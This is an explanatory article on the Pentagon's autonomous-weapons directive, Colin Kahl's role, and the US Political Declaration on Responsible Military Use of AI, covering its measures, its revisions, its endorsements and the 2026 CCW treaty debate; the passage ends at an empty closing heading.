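# Colin Kahl and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

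## The Pentagon policy behind the Declaration, 2012 to February 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy sets out non-binding guidelines for how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States drafted the Declaration and asks other governments to endorse it. Bonnie Jenkins, then Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, announced it at a conference in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The State Department launched it, but much of the content came from the Department of Defense, where Colin Kahl was then head of policy.

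Kahl, a political scientist who now directs an international studies institute at Stanford University, served as Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from April 2021 to July 2023. The under secretary is the Secretary of Defense's chief civilian adviser on strategy. The office's staff work on alliances and planning guidance, take part in the budget process, and write standing rules on subjects that span the armed services. One of those rules, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, connects Kahl with the Declaration. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl called it the directive "which my office drafted". His office drafted the January 2023 version, but the first version is ten years older, and its most important sentence has hardly changed since.

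### Four documents, 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on 21 November 2012. No other country had yet published so detailed a policy on the subject. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted it. Its central rule is that any weapon with autonomous functions must be designed to leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the later revision, Scharre describes that phrase as a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks and notes that the revisers did not change it.

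The second document sets five ethical principles for all of the department's AI, not only weapons. The Secretary of Defense adopted them on 21 February 2020. Personnel must use judgment and care and remain responsible for what the systems do ("responsible"). They must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias ("equitable"). The relevant staff must understand how a system works and be able to audit its data and design ("traceable"). Each system must have defined uses and be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service ("reliable"). People must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways ("governable").

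A Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which dealt with putting the principles into practice, followed in 2022 under the name of a department-wide working council. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, quote its account of appropriate care, under which staff should consider the risks from the outset of an AI project while keeping development at the pace that defence strategy demands. Kahl can claim little credit for this work, since the principles came fourteen months before he took office.

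The fourth document is the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved and which took effect on 25 January 2023. Department rules call for directives to be renewed, updated or cancelled within ten years, and the 2012 version had reached that limit. The revision added the five principles to weapons policy and required any weapon that uses AI to be consistent with the 2022 strategy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it to the press, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change".

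### How the senior review works

The first step is to classify the weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the glossary's fairly strict definition of a group, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but "any tank of this model" does not.

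Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process, provided they have no autonomous mode. So do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, so long as they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
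- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed drones. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

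Every other autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. At the first stage, they must confirm that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends (or else stop, or ask an operator), that it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review are in place. At the second, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, its operators are trained, its software can be corrected quickly, and the legal review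 is complete.

According to Scharre's comparison of the two versions, the 2023 policy is stricter in some ways and looser in others. It adds a limit on geographic area to the 2012 limit on time. An approved weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, and acquisition officials must document why a weapon does not need one. However, a new exemption for uncrewed vehicles would let the Pentagon put a supervised defensive system such as the Navy's Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The required measures also now need only "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, rather than "ensure" it, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

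The Deputy Secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review in force. The 2023 clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a law enacted since then requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

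The policy does not ban any type of weapon. A proposal either falls under an exemption or goes to the reviewers, who may approve anything that meets the criteria. Both sides had misread the 2012 text on this point. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that campaigners took it for a moratorium because it had a ten-year life, although every Pentagon directive has one, while some leaders inside the department saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier. Horowitz gave the same account at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank (transcript, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). He said outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement", while insiders thought such weapons were off limits. A main purpose of the revision was to correct these misunderstandings.

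The review is a heavy procedure on paper, and Horowitz called it a "huge bureaucratic lift", but the public has no case from which to judge how demanding it is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. After the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

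### What Kahl's office did

Kahl's most concrete personal contribution was creating the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which brought together policy work on AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had written on how militaries adopt new technology, joined the Pentagon in April 2022 and became the office's director.

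The cover page of the 2023 directive names the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy as the originating component, which supports Kahl's remark about who drafted it. The under secretary is one of the three approvers at both stages, receives the requests for review (addressed to the director of Horowitz's office), and approves the department's position on foreign sales. He also supervises a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the reviewers. Task & Purpose's *In first update in a decade*, a news report on the revision, described Kahl as running that group, but under the directive the under secretary appoints its chair.

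Kahl headed the organisation that wrote the revision, Horowitz directed the office responsible for the subject and explained the revision in public, and Hicks approved it. All three defended a standard of human judgment that dated from 2012.

### Judgment or control

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published their objections in February 2023. They credited the Pentagon with being serious about having a policy but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers. The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or specify who decides what is appropriate. It permits waivers, and it allows weapons that select people as targets, subject to a review that officials conduct out of public view. It binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has played an active part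 in armed drone operations.

The revisers had also deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats had resisted for years. Many supporters of a treaty want the law to require meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch takes control to cover both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Judgment alone is a looser requirement, because a commander can exercise it hours beforehand, by deciding that a certain weapon may attack a certain kind of target in a certain area, and then have no further part in what happens. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that "control" had raised questions about its meaning and that dropping it was cleaner. The complaint is fair, but "appropriate" is no clearer. Washington has defended the vagueness as deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026)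 cites a 2016 American statement that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates.

Kahl discussed the same question in the 2025 podcast, where his paraphrase made the directive sound stricter than it is. He said it requires "meaningful degrees of human oversight and judgment" at all times, but the text says "appropriate levels" and does not specify that they apply at all times. His own position was that people should make every decision to use force, be confident that the result will be lawful and what they intended, and be accountable for it. He said this does not require a person to steer the weapon all the way to the target, since jamming will often make that impossible.

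His example was the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals. In one mode, a pilot detects an enemy radar, locks the missile on to it and fires. In the other, as Kahl described it, the pilot fires before any radar is on. The missile loiters until a decoy provokes the enemy into switching a radar on, then attacks that radar, though no one selected it as the target. Kahl doesn't object to this, because the military has good reason to trust the sensor, and he takes the same view of a drone guided by computer vision. He considers it "just a weapon" if its users trust it to act as they intend and are content with the moral and legal consequences.

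Under the directive's glossary, whether the missile in the example counts as autonomous depends on how its crew uses it. The glossary classes some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the targets an operator has selected. A crew that has located one radar and is waiting for it to switch on would meet that condition. If the crew instead fired at whatever enemy radar might appear, the missile would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a general class of targets is not a selected group. Just Security makes a similar point about the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radars since the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

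Kahl's missile example only partly answers Human Rights Watch. It shows that militaries have long used weapons that pick out their final target unaided, and that requiring continuous human steering would rule out some familiar ones. But the group had not asked for continuous steering, and it conceded that an exemption for defensive weapons aimed at objects "may be legitimate". Its hardest objection to answer concerns weapons aimed at people. A missile can recognise a radar by its signal, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on whether he is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender, and it is far harder to tell these apart with a camera. Kahl's test of trust could in principle exclude such weapons if the reviewers applied it strictly. However, it leaves the decision with officials whose reviews remain secret, which was Human Rights Watch's original concern. When his interviewer,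 Chivvis, objected that past practice does not make a thing right, Kahl agreed.

### The Hague, February 2023

Three weeks after the revised directive took effect, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's Call to Action, a general appeal for the responsible military use of AI. The United States also unveiled its own text there, the Declaration, which China did not endorse.

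Jenkins announced the Declaration, saying "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms" (Reuters, *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*, 2023). At the CSIS event in January 2024, Horowitz called it a collaboration throughout the US government and part of a "through line" from the directive into foreign policy. Shawn Steene, who worked on the Declaration, was a senior adviser on autonomous weapons in the policy organisation that Kahl headed. Writing with Jenks, an Army legal adviser, Steene cited the directive's two senior reviews as an example of the high-level oversight that the Declaration calls on other states to provide. He and Jenks credited the text to civilian and military staff of the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners, and did not single out Kahl.

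## What the Declaration asks of states, and how the text changed during 2023

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) has two versions. The one Jenkins announced in The Hague in February had twelve measures, and no other government had publicly endorsed it. By November, American diplomats had negotiated the wording with other governments. The November version has ten measures and is the one that states have endorsed.

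The Declaration fits on two pages. The preamble sets out general aims, including that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command. The ten measures follow, lettered A to J, each a sentence or two on what states "should" do. Next come six commitments on what endorsing states "will" do. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. They will also support other efforts towards lawful use, keep talking to one another, refine or add to the measures, and promote them to other countries. A closing paragraph defines AI and autonomy.

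The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a much wider category than weapons. In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the November text, Steene and Jenks say the category includes software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence, runs payroll or helps decide promotions.

None of this adds to a state's legal obligations, but some of what the Declaration recommends was already law. *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), a Duke University blog post, quotes an email about this problem from Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict. He wrote that states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and that a commander who sends a destructive AI system into battle must already understand how it is likely to behave there. He feared governments would treat such duties as optional once they appeared in a list of non-binding practices,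 and he wanted a caveat to prevent this. The November preamble added a sentence requiring military AI to comply with international law, but the measures still do not separate existing duties from new recommendations.

### The ten measures

Measures A, B and C concern law and oversight. A defence ministry would have to make its armed forces adopt the Declaration's principles (A), take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use of AI lawful (B), and have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" systems (C). Under B, states would also have to consider how AI could help protect civilians. Steene and Jenks suggest that the legal steps under B could also include law-of-war training and a way to report violations. They read C as requiring more than the general supervision that any ministry exercises.

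Most of the Declaration's wording on design and testing comes from the Pentagon's 2020 principles. It asks a ministry to write down what each system is for (H), then test its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for as long as it stays in service (I). If the system keeps learning after delivery, the ministry must also check that its critical safety features still work. These requirements closely follow the "reliable" principle in the U.S. Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*. Measure F, which requires that defence staff be able to audit a system's data sources, design and documentation, comes from the "traceable" principle. Measure D, on unintended bias, comes from the "equitable" principle, although the measure's call for "proactive steps" matches the wording of NATO's principles for AI in defence.

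Under measure E, people who develop, deploy or use a system should exercise "appropriate care", a shortened form of the Pentagon's "responsible" principle. Under measure G, anyone who uses a system or approves its use needs enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Pentagon's five principles do not mention automation bias.

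Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as a system's ability to detect and prevent unintended effects, or its operators' ability to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon and NATO list both abilities under "governable" or "governability". A safeguard can itself be automatic. Steene and Jenks cite the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could.

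Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the United States Military Academy, thinks J might be legally binding even though the Declaration as a whole is not. In the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), he argues that existing law does not require a safeguard against every kind of unintended behaviour, so a state that publicly promises one seems to accept a new restriction. The International Court of Justice once held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the comparison looks strained because the court relied on clear and specific terms, while J is full of words like "should", "appropriate" and "such as". Nasu's other argument, that J could lead to customary law, describes a slower process but is more plausible. This would happen if many armed forces built in similar safeguards and came to regard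 them as legally required, and the resulting law would also bind states that never endorsed the Declaration, unless they had objected.

### From twelve measures to ten

| Subject (November letter) | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (A) | "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Lawful use (B) | "effective steps" so that states "only" use AI lawfully | "appropriate steps"; no "only"; new sentence on protecting civilians |
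| Senior oversight (C) | covers "all" high-consequence systems | no "all"; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Bias (D) | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
| Care (E) | includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | no mention of human judgment |
| Audit (F) | "auditable" | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Training (G) | understanding of capabilities and limits | the same, plus automation bias |
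| Defined uses (H) | same wording | same wording |
| Testing (I) | a monitoring process for self-learning systems | monitoring is one example of a suitable process |
| Safeguards (J) | systems must have a means of deactivation | deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
| Nuclear weapons | human control and involvement | no measure |
| Further talks | a measure, which also covers exports | a commitment, with no mention of exports |

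In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Michael Depp (2024), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, judged every change except the nuclear one to be an improvement or "exceedingly minor". He welcomed the added reference to automation bias and the demand that a system's documentation be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable by them. The revision moved the pledge to continue discussions from the measures to the commitments, though Depp wrote that it had been abandoned. The revision did drop a request that states consider how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI.

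His verdict is too generous. Under the February text, states were to design their systems so that operators could switch them off, but by November an off switch was only one example of an "appropriate" safeguard. Monitoring of self-learning systems also became an example. Senior officials no longer have to oversee "all" high-consequence systems, and ministries no longer have to publish their principles, although the commitments do require them to release some information.

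The cut to measure E is more surprising because it removed the United States' own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". As a result, a government can endorse the November text without accepting even the American standard for the use of force. Steene and Jenks do not explain why the phrase was removed.

The definition of AI changed as well. In the February version, the last example of what AI does was "taking action", according to the American Journal of International Law's note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). In November it was "generating recommendations", and a new sentence clarified that an AI application may either steer a physical system or work entirely in software. The new wording suits a document that covers advisory tools as well as weapons.

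### The missing nuclear measure

Under the February text, states were to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made the same promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American Journal of International Law's note called the measure the Declaration's "one significant innovation", since the rest largely restated Pentagon and NATO principles for an international audience. A senior State Department official described the measure to reporters the day before the launch, and Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) reported it as one of the text's key aspects.

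By November the nuclear provision was gone. Depp attributes this to the many signatories who felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. That is plausible, since a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to sign a statement on how their owners should manage them. But Depp is an outside analyst and cites no official or document to support this explanation. No American official appears to have explained the deletion in public. Steene and Jenks do not mention it, and Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, notes it without giving a reason.

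The practical loss is probably smaller than it looks. The three governments that made the 2022 promise are still committed to it, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024. Depp points out that India, Pakistan and Israel had made no such statement, but they had not endorsed the Declaration either, so keeping the measure would not have committed them. The United States gave up the chance to have dozens of non-nuclear states on record supporting the principle. Kahn and Depp both recommend a separate agreement among the nuclear powers, and Depp would start with the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

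The Duke post had objected to the measure for a different reason. If a text requires human control only for nuclear weapons, lawyers might infer that other weapons do not need it. The deletion removed the basis for that inference, but also the only measure that used the phrase "human control". Measure E no longer includes "human judgment", so the ten measures contain neither of the rival standards for autonomous weapons. The closest remaining wording is in measure G, under which trained staff should be able to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using a system.

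### Who decides what is appropriate

How much an endorsing state has promised depends heavily on the words "appropriate", "relevant", "minimize" and "unintended". Steene and Jenks defend all of them.

They argue that states should minimise bias because nobody can eliminate it. The text refers to unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. An army short of air defence officers might want its promotion software to favour them, or to favour people who speak a needed language. The measure on care refers to "relevant" personnel because different people develop, deploy and use a system, and many have nothing to do with it. The word "appropriate" lets states match their effort to the danger. Testing should be more rigorous and safeguards stronger when a failure would have worse consequences.

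These are sensible reasons for flexible wording, since a single testing standard for payroll software and missiles would be either far too strict for the software or dangerously lax for the missiles. However, these reasons do not explain why each government should be the only judge of its own compliance. Michael Klare made this objection on the day of the launch in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), arguing that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity".

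The revision did little to answer him. Steene and Jenks say outright that measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment audit its systems. A state has to release only the information it considers "appropriate".

The United States replies that openness can partly substitute for enforcement. The *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023) said that the United States had committed itself to every practice on the list and had published policies describing how it was implementing them, unlike Russia and China. The policies are public, but the Pentagon declines to discuss its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot check how officials apply them.

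Nasu points out that flexible wording also leaves engineers to work out how a machine can measure "unintended behavior." A time limit may stop a weapon after its performance has already degraded, or while it is still useful. A rule that shuts a system down when it loses contact with its operator would defeat much of the purpose of autonomy. He thinks the right threshold depends on which function is failing. A small mapping drone that starts bumping into obstacles can carry on, but a drone with explosives should stop at even a slight decline in its ability to tell fighters from civilians. The Declaration provides no such thresholds, and Nasu expects developers will eventually have to write them.

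### An example: software that recommends targets

Suppose an army buys software to help a brigade commander find enemy artillery. The software combines drone video with radar data and produces a list of suspected guns, each with a confidence score. An officer checks the list and the commander decides what to attack. The Declaration covers this software because it is a military AI capability, even though it does not fire anything and so is not an autonomous weapon system.

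The ministry would first define the use narrowly, perhaps as detecting artillery in open country with two named types of sensor. If the army later wanted to look for individual fighters in a city, it would need a new definition and new tests. The tests would have to resemble the intended use, with decoys, wrecks, farm machinery and bad weather, and the testers would repeat them when the software changed. The developers would keep records of the training images and design choices so that the army's auditors could trace the cause of errors, such as mistaking a tractor for a howitzer.

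Officers would study the software's mistakes as well as its successes. A good course might add false targets to the list to see who approves them. Because a wrong recommendation could kill civilians, a senior official should oversee the project during development and deployment. Steene and Jenks note that measure C does not cover use, so that official need not be involved in individual strikes. The brigade would also need a way to respond if, for example, enemy decoys began to fill the list with false targets. The obvious response is to switch the software off, but the November wording allows the ministry to choose a different safeguard.

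An army that did all this would be safer than one that did not, but would still have a lot of freedom. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in testing, the ministry may decide that this is good enough, because the Declaration sets no maximum error rate. At that rate, if the software lists 200 targets in a day, about 20 will be mistakes. No measure sets a minimum time for the decision, so a commander could spend 30 seconds on each target and get through the list in 100 minutes. No outside inspector would have a right to see the test results.

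International humanitarian law would still apply to every strike, and the confidence score cannot settle whether a strike is lawful. A score of 90 per cent estimates how likely the object is to be a gun, but does not cover who is standing next to it or whether the military gain would justify the harm to them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". The Declaration's main safeguard against this is training to counter automation bias, and each state decides how much training is enough.

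The army could also take the commander out of individual decisions by linking the software to armed drones and letting them attack any gun they found in a chosen area. It would then have built an autonomous weapon system. The ministry would have to define that use, test it, put safeguards in place and have senior officials oversee it. But the Declaration does not require a person to approve each strike, and it sets no limits on the area, duration or scale of the attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) criticised that omission in the February text. In the United States, such a weapon would have to pass the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 unless it qualified for an exemption or a waiver. Another endorsing state could use the form of senior oversight it considered appropriate.

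## Endorsements since November 2023 and the dispute over a binding treaty

The revised text won the public support that the February version had lacked. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. When the U.S. State Department launched the Declaration's implementation on 13 November, 46 states had endorsed it, including the United States. Vergun (2023) reported 47 on 22 November in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. In January 2024 Horowitz counted 51, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. In late October 2024 Hicks told a Washington forum that almost 60 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. Officials do not appear to have announced a higher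 total since.

Kahl had no part in this as an official. He left the Pentagon in July 2023, more than three months before Harris's announcement, and Sasha Baker was its policy chief by the time the endorsements came in.

Most of America's main allies have endorsed the declaration. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post named Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among the November 2023 group. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds Türkiye and every member of the European Union. Depp noted in March 2024 that more than half the endorsing states were European, but that the group also included Libya and the Dominican Republic.

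China, Russia and North Korea had not endorsed the declaration as of November 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. India, Pakistan and Israel had not endorsed it by March 2024. Unless one of these six has joined since, the United States, Britain and France are the only endorsers among the nine nuclear-armed states. Depp was also concerned that two countries friendlier to the United States, Norway and the Philippines, had not endorsed it. The United States hopes to base autonomous systems in the Philippines, and joint operations would be difficult if the Philippine government thought those systems were unsafe.

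### What the endorsing states did next

The first meeting took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The Declaration had 54 endorsing states by then. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 of them attended, along with 14 observer countries that had not endorsed. They set up three working groups and divided nine of the ten measures among them:

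- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care, auditing and training (E, F and G).
- **Oversight**, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias (B, C and D).

Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the United States chose assurance because it had the most to offer on technical questions. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice. Matthew Johnson, chief architect of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials, walked delegates through the toolkit and answered their questions. He said afterwards that the task was to turn principles into tests and measurements that a ministry could use to show it was following them.

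The groups had a year to prepare for a second conference in 2025, but they do not appear to have published any results. Supporters of the Declaration also held a side event at the United Nations. UN Web TV's undated listing mentions expert exchanges and training for states that need it, but does not name any country that had made changes.

No endorsing state appears to have published evidence that it changed a practice because of the Declaration, though some may have made changes privately. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, valued the meetings partly because governments could discuss their difficulties without activists or the press present. Even a visible reform would be hard to attribute to the Declaration, since NATO members already had similar principles. The public record after the first meeting is mostly a list of the states that joined, with very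 little about what they did.

### Three objections to the Declaration

Klare's complaint that a state could endorse the measures and then ignore them was part of a broader assessment by the Arms Control Association, whose experts called the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the militarisation of AI. Mortelmans replied that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", because the meetings would help states to meet the standards they had accepted. This is a reasonable answer for armed forces that want to use AI carefully but don't know how, since a ministry that has never tested a machine-learning system needs instruction more than inspection.

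It does not address Klare's concern about governments acting in bad faith. Being voluntary and being unverified are separate faults, though the Declaration's critics tend to treat them as one. A voluntary text can still require annual reports or visits by other members' experts. Endorsing states could have added such a requirement, but there is no sign that they have.

The second objection is that one government wrote the text. CNAS's April 2023 commentary *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* called it a "unilateral statement", and Depp later wrote that the United States had been "largely speaking alone". The November revision largely answers this objection. Other governments obtained changes to the wording, and the United States was only one of the five countries chosen to lead the working groups.

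Depp argued that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior". Canada and the Netherlands would probably have tested their military AI even without the Declaration. The states whose conduct most worries the US government have not endorsed it, and the text gives them no particular reason to do so.

The CNAS commentary also warned that without significant American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". The United States made that effort for about eighteen months, which brought the number of endorsing states to almost 60. By February 2026, however, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Horowitz's use of the past tense carries some weight because he used to work at the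 Pentagon, and the warning seems to have been right.

A treaty can also lose members. Reuters reported in ThePrint that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. But a government that leaves a treaty has to give formal notice and face criticism, while a voluntary group can simply stop meeting.

### What treaty supporters want

Most governments that want new law on autonomous weapons want to ban some and regulate the rest. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would also prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. This approach could allow a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, perhaps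 with limits on where and for how long it operates, but would ban a drone that searches a town for people to kill.

Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, says about a dozen oppose it, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating one, because states still had basic disagreements. Washington feared that a treaty would deny useful weapons to the countries that obeyed it and do nothing about dangerous software outside weapons.

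The main forum for the treaty debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members asked a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Under a Dutch chair, the group drafted a text and revised it from session to session. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system much as the Pentagon does.

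In March 2026, states discussed a version that proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to keep such weapons within the law. The phrase combines the two rival standards, neither of which appears in the Declaration's measures.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitoring project linked to Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 supporters by the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belong to the CCW, which is more than half its members. Some of the 76 have not said that the result should be binding, so the figure is not a count of treaty supporters.

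The United States contested the draft as a participant in the talks, and was among the five countries that spoke most often at the March session. In the final week, diplomats quoted by Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments to support its position. A senior diplomat thought the American stance had hardened over the previous six months, though another took these requests as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting.

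A second forum is the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto but resolutions are only recommendations. In October 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced the latest vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States has preferred to keep substantive discussions in the CCW. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it praised the CCW's expert group because its delegations regularly include military, technical and legal specialists, and said the group's mandate already pointed towards an instrument.

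### The November 2026 conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. In a paper submitted on 4 November, the United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument.

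According to Edwards, the United States argues that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has shown that they are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions. It also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used well. In its view, states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes, and such rules avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty.

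The point about inherent indiscriminateness would count against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but Türk and Human Rights Watch are asking for bans on particular kinds. The claim about updating is true in principle, but endorsing states do not appear to have revised the Declaration since November 2023, despite three years of rapid change in AI. Although voluntary, the Declaration also divides states into members and non-members, with China and Russia among the non-members.

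The American legal argument is harder to dismiss, because a commander who uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may already be breaking the law, whatever the weapon's level of autonomy. Treaty supporters want a rule that applies earlier, when a government decides whether to build or buy the weapon, and that does not depend on how each government interprets the law's general principles.

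Halfway through the week, the campaign put support for a binding instrument at 98 states (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That support was not enough to secure a treaty, because the CCW works by consensus and any member can block a decision. The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

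That verb was a compromise. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate instead. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement".

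The United States got part of what it wanted. It avoided a commitment to negotiate a treaty, but the work is to last two years instead of five, and its proposal for a non-binding instrument did not become the agreed aim.

### Does the Declaration divert effort from a treaty?

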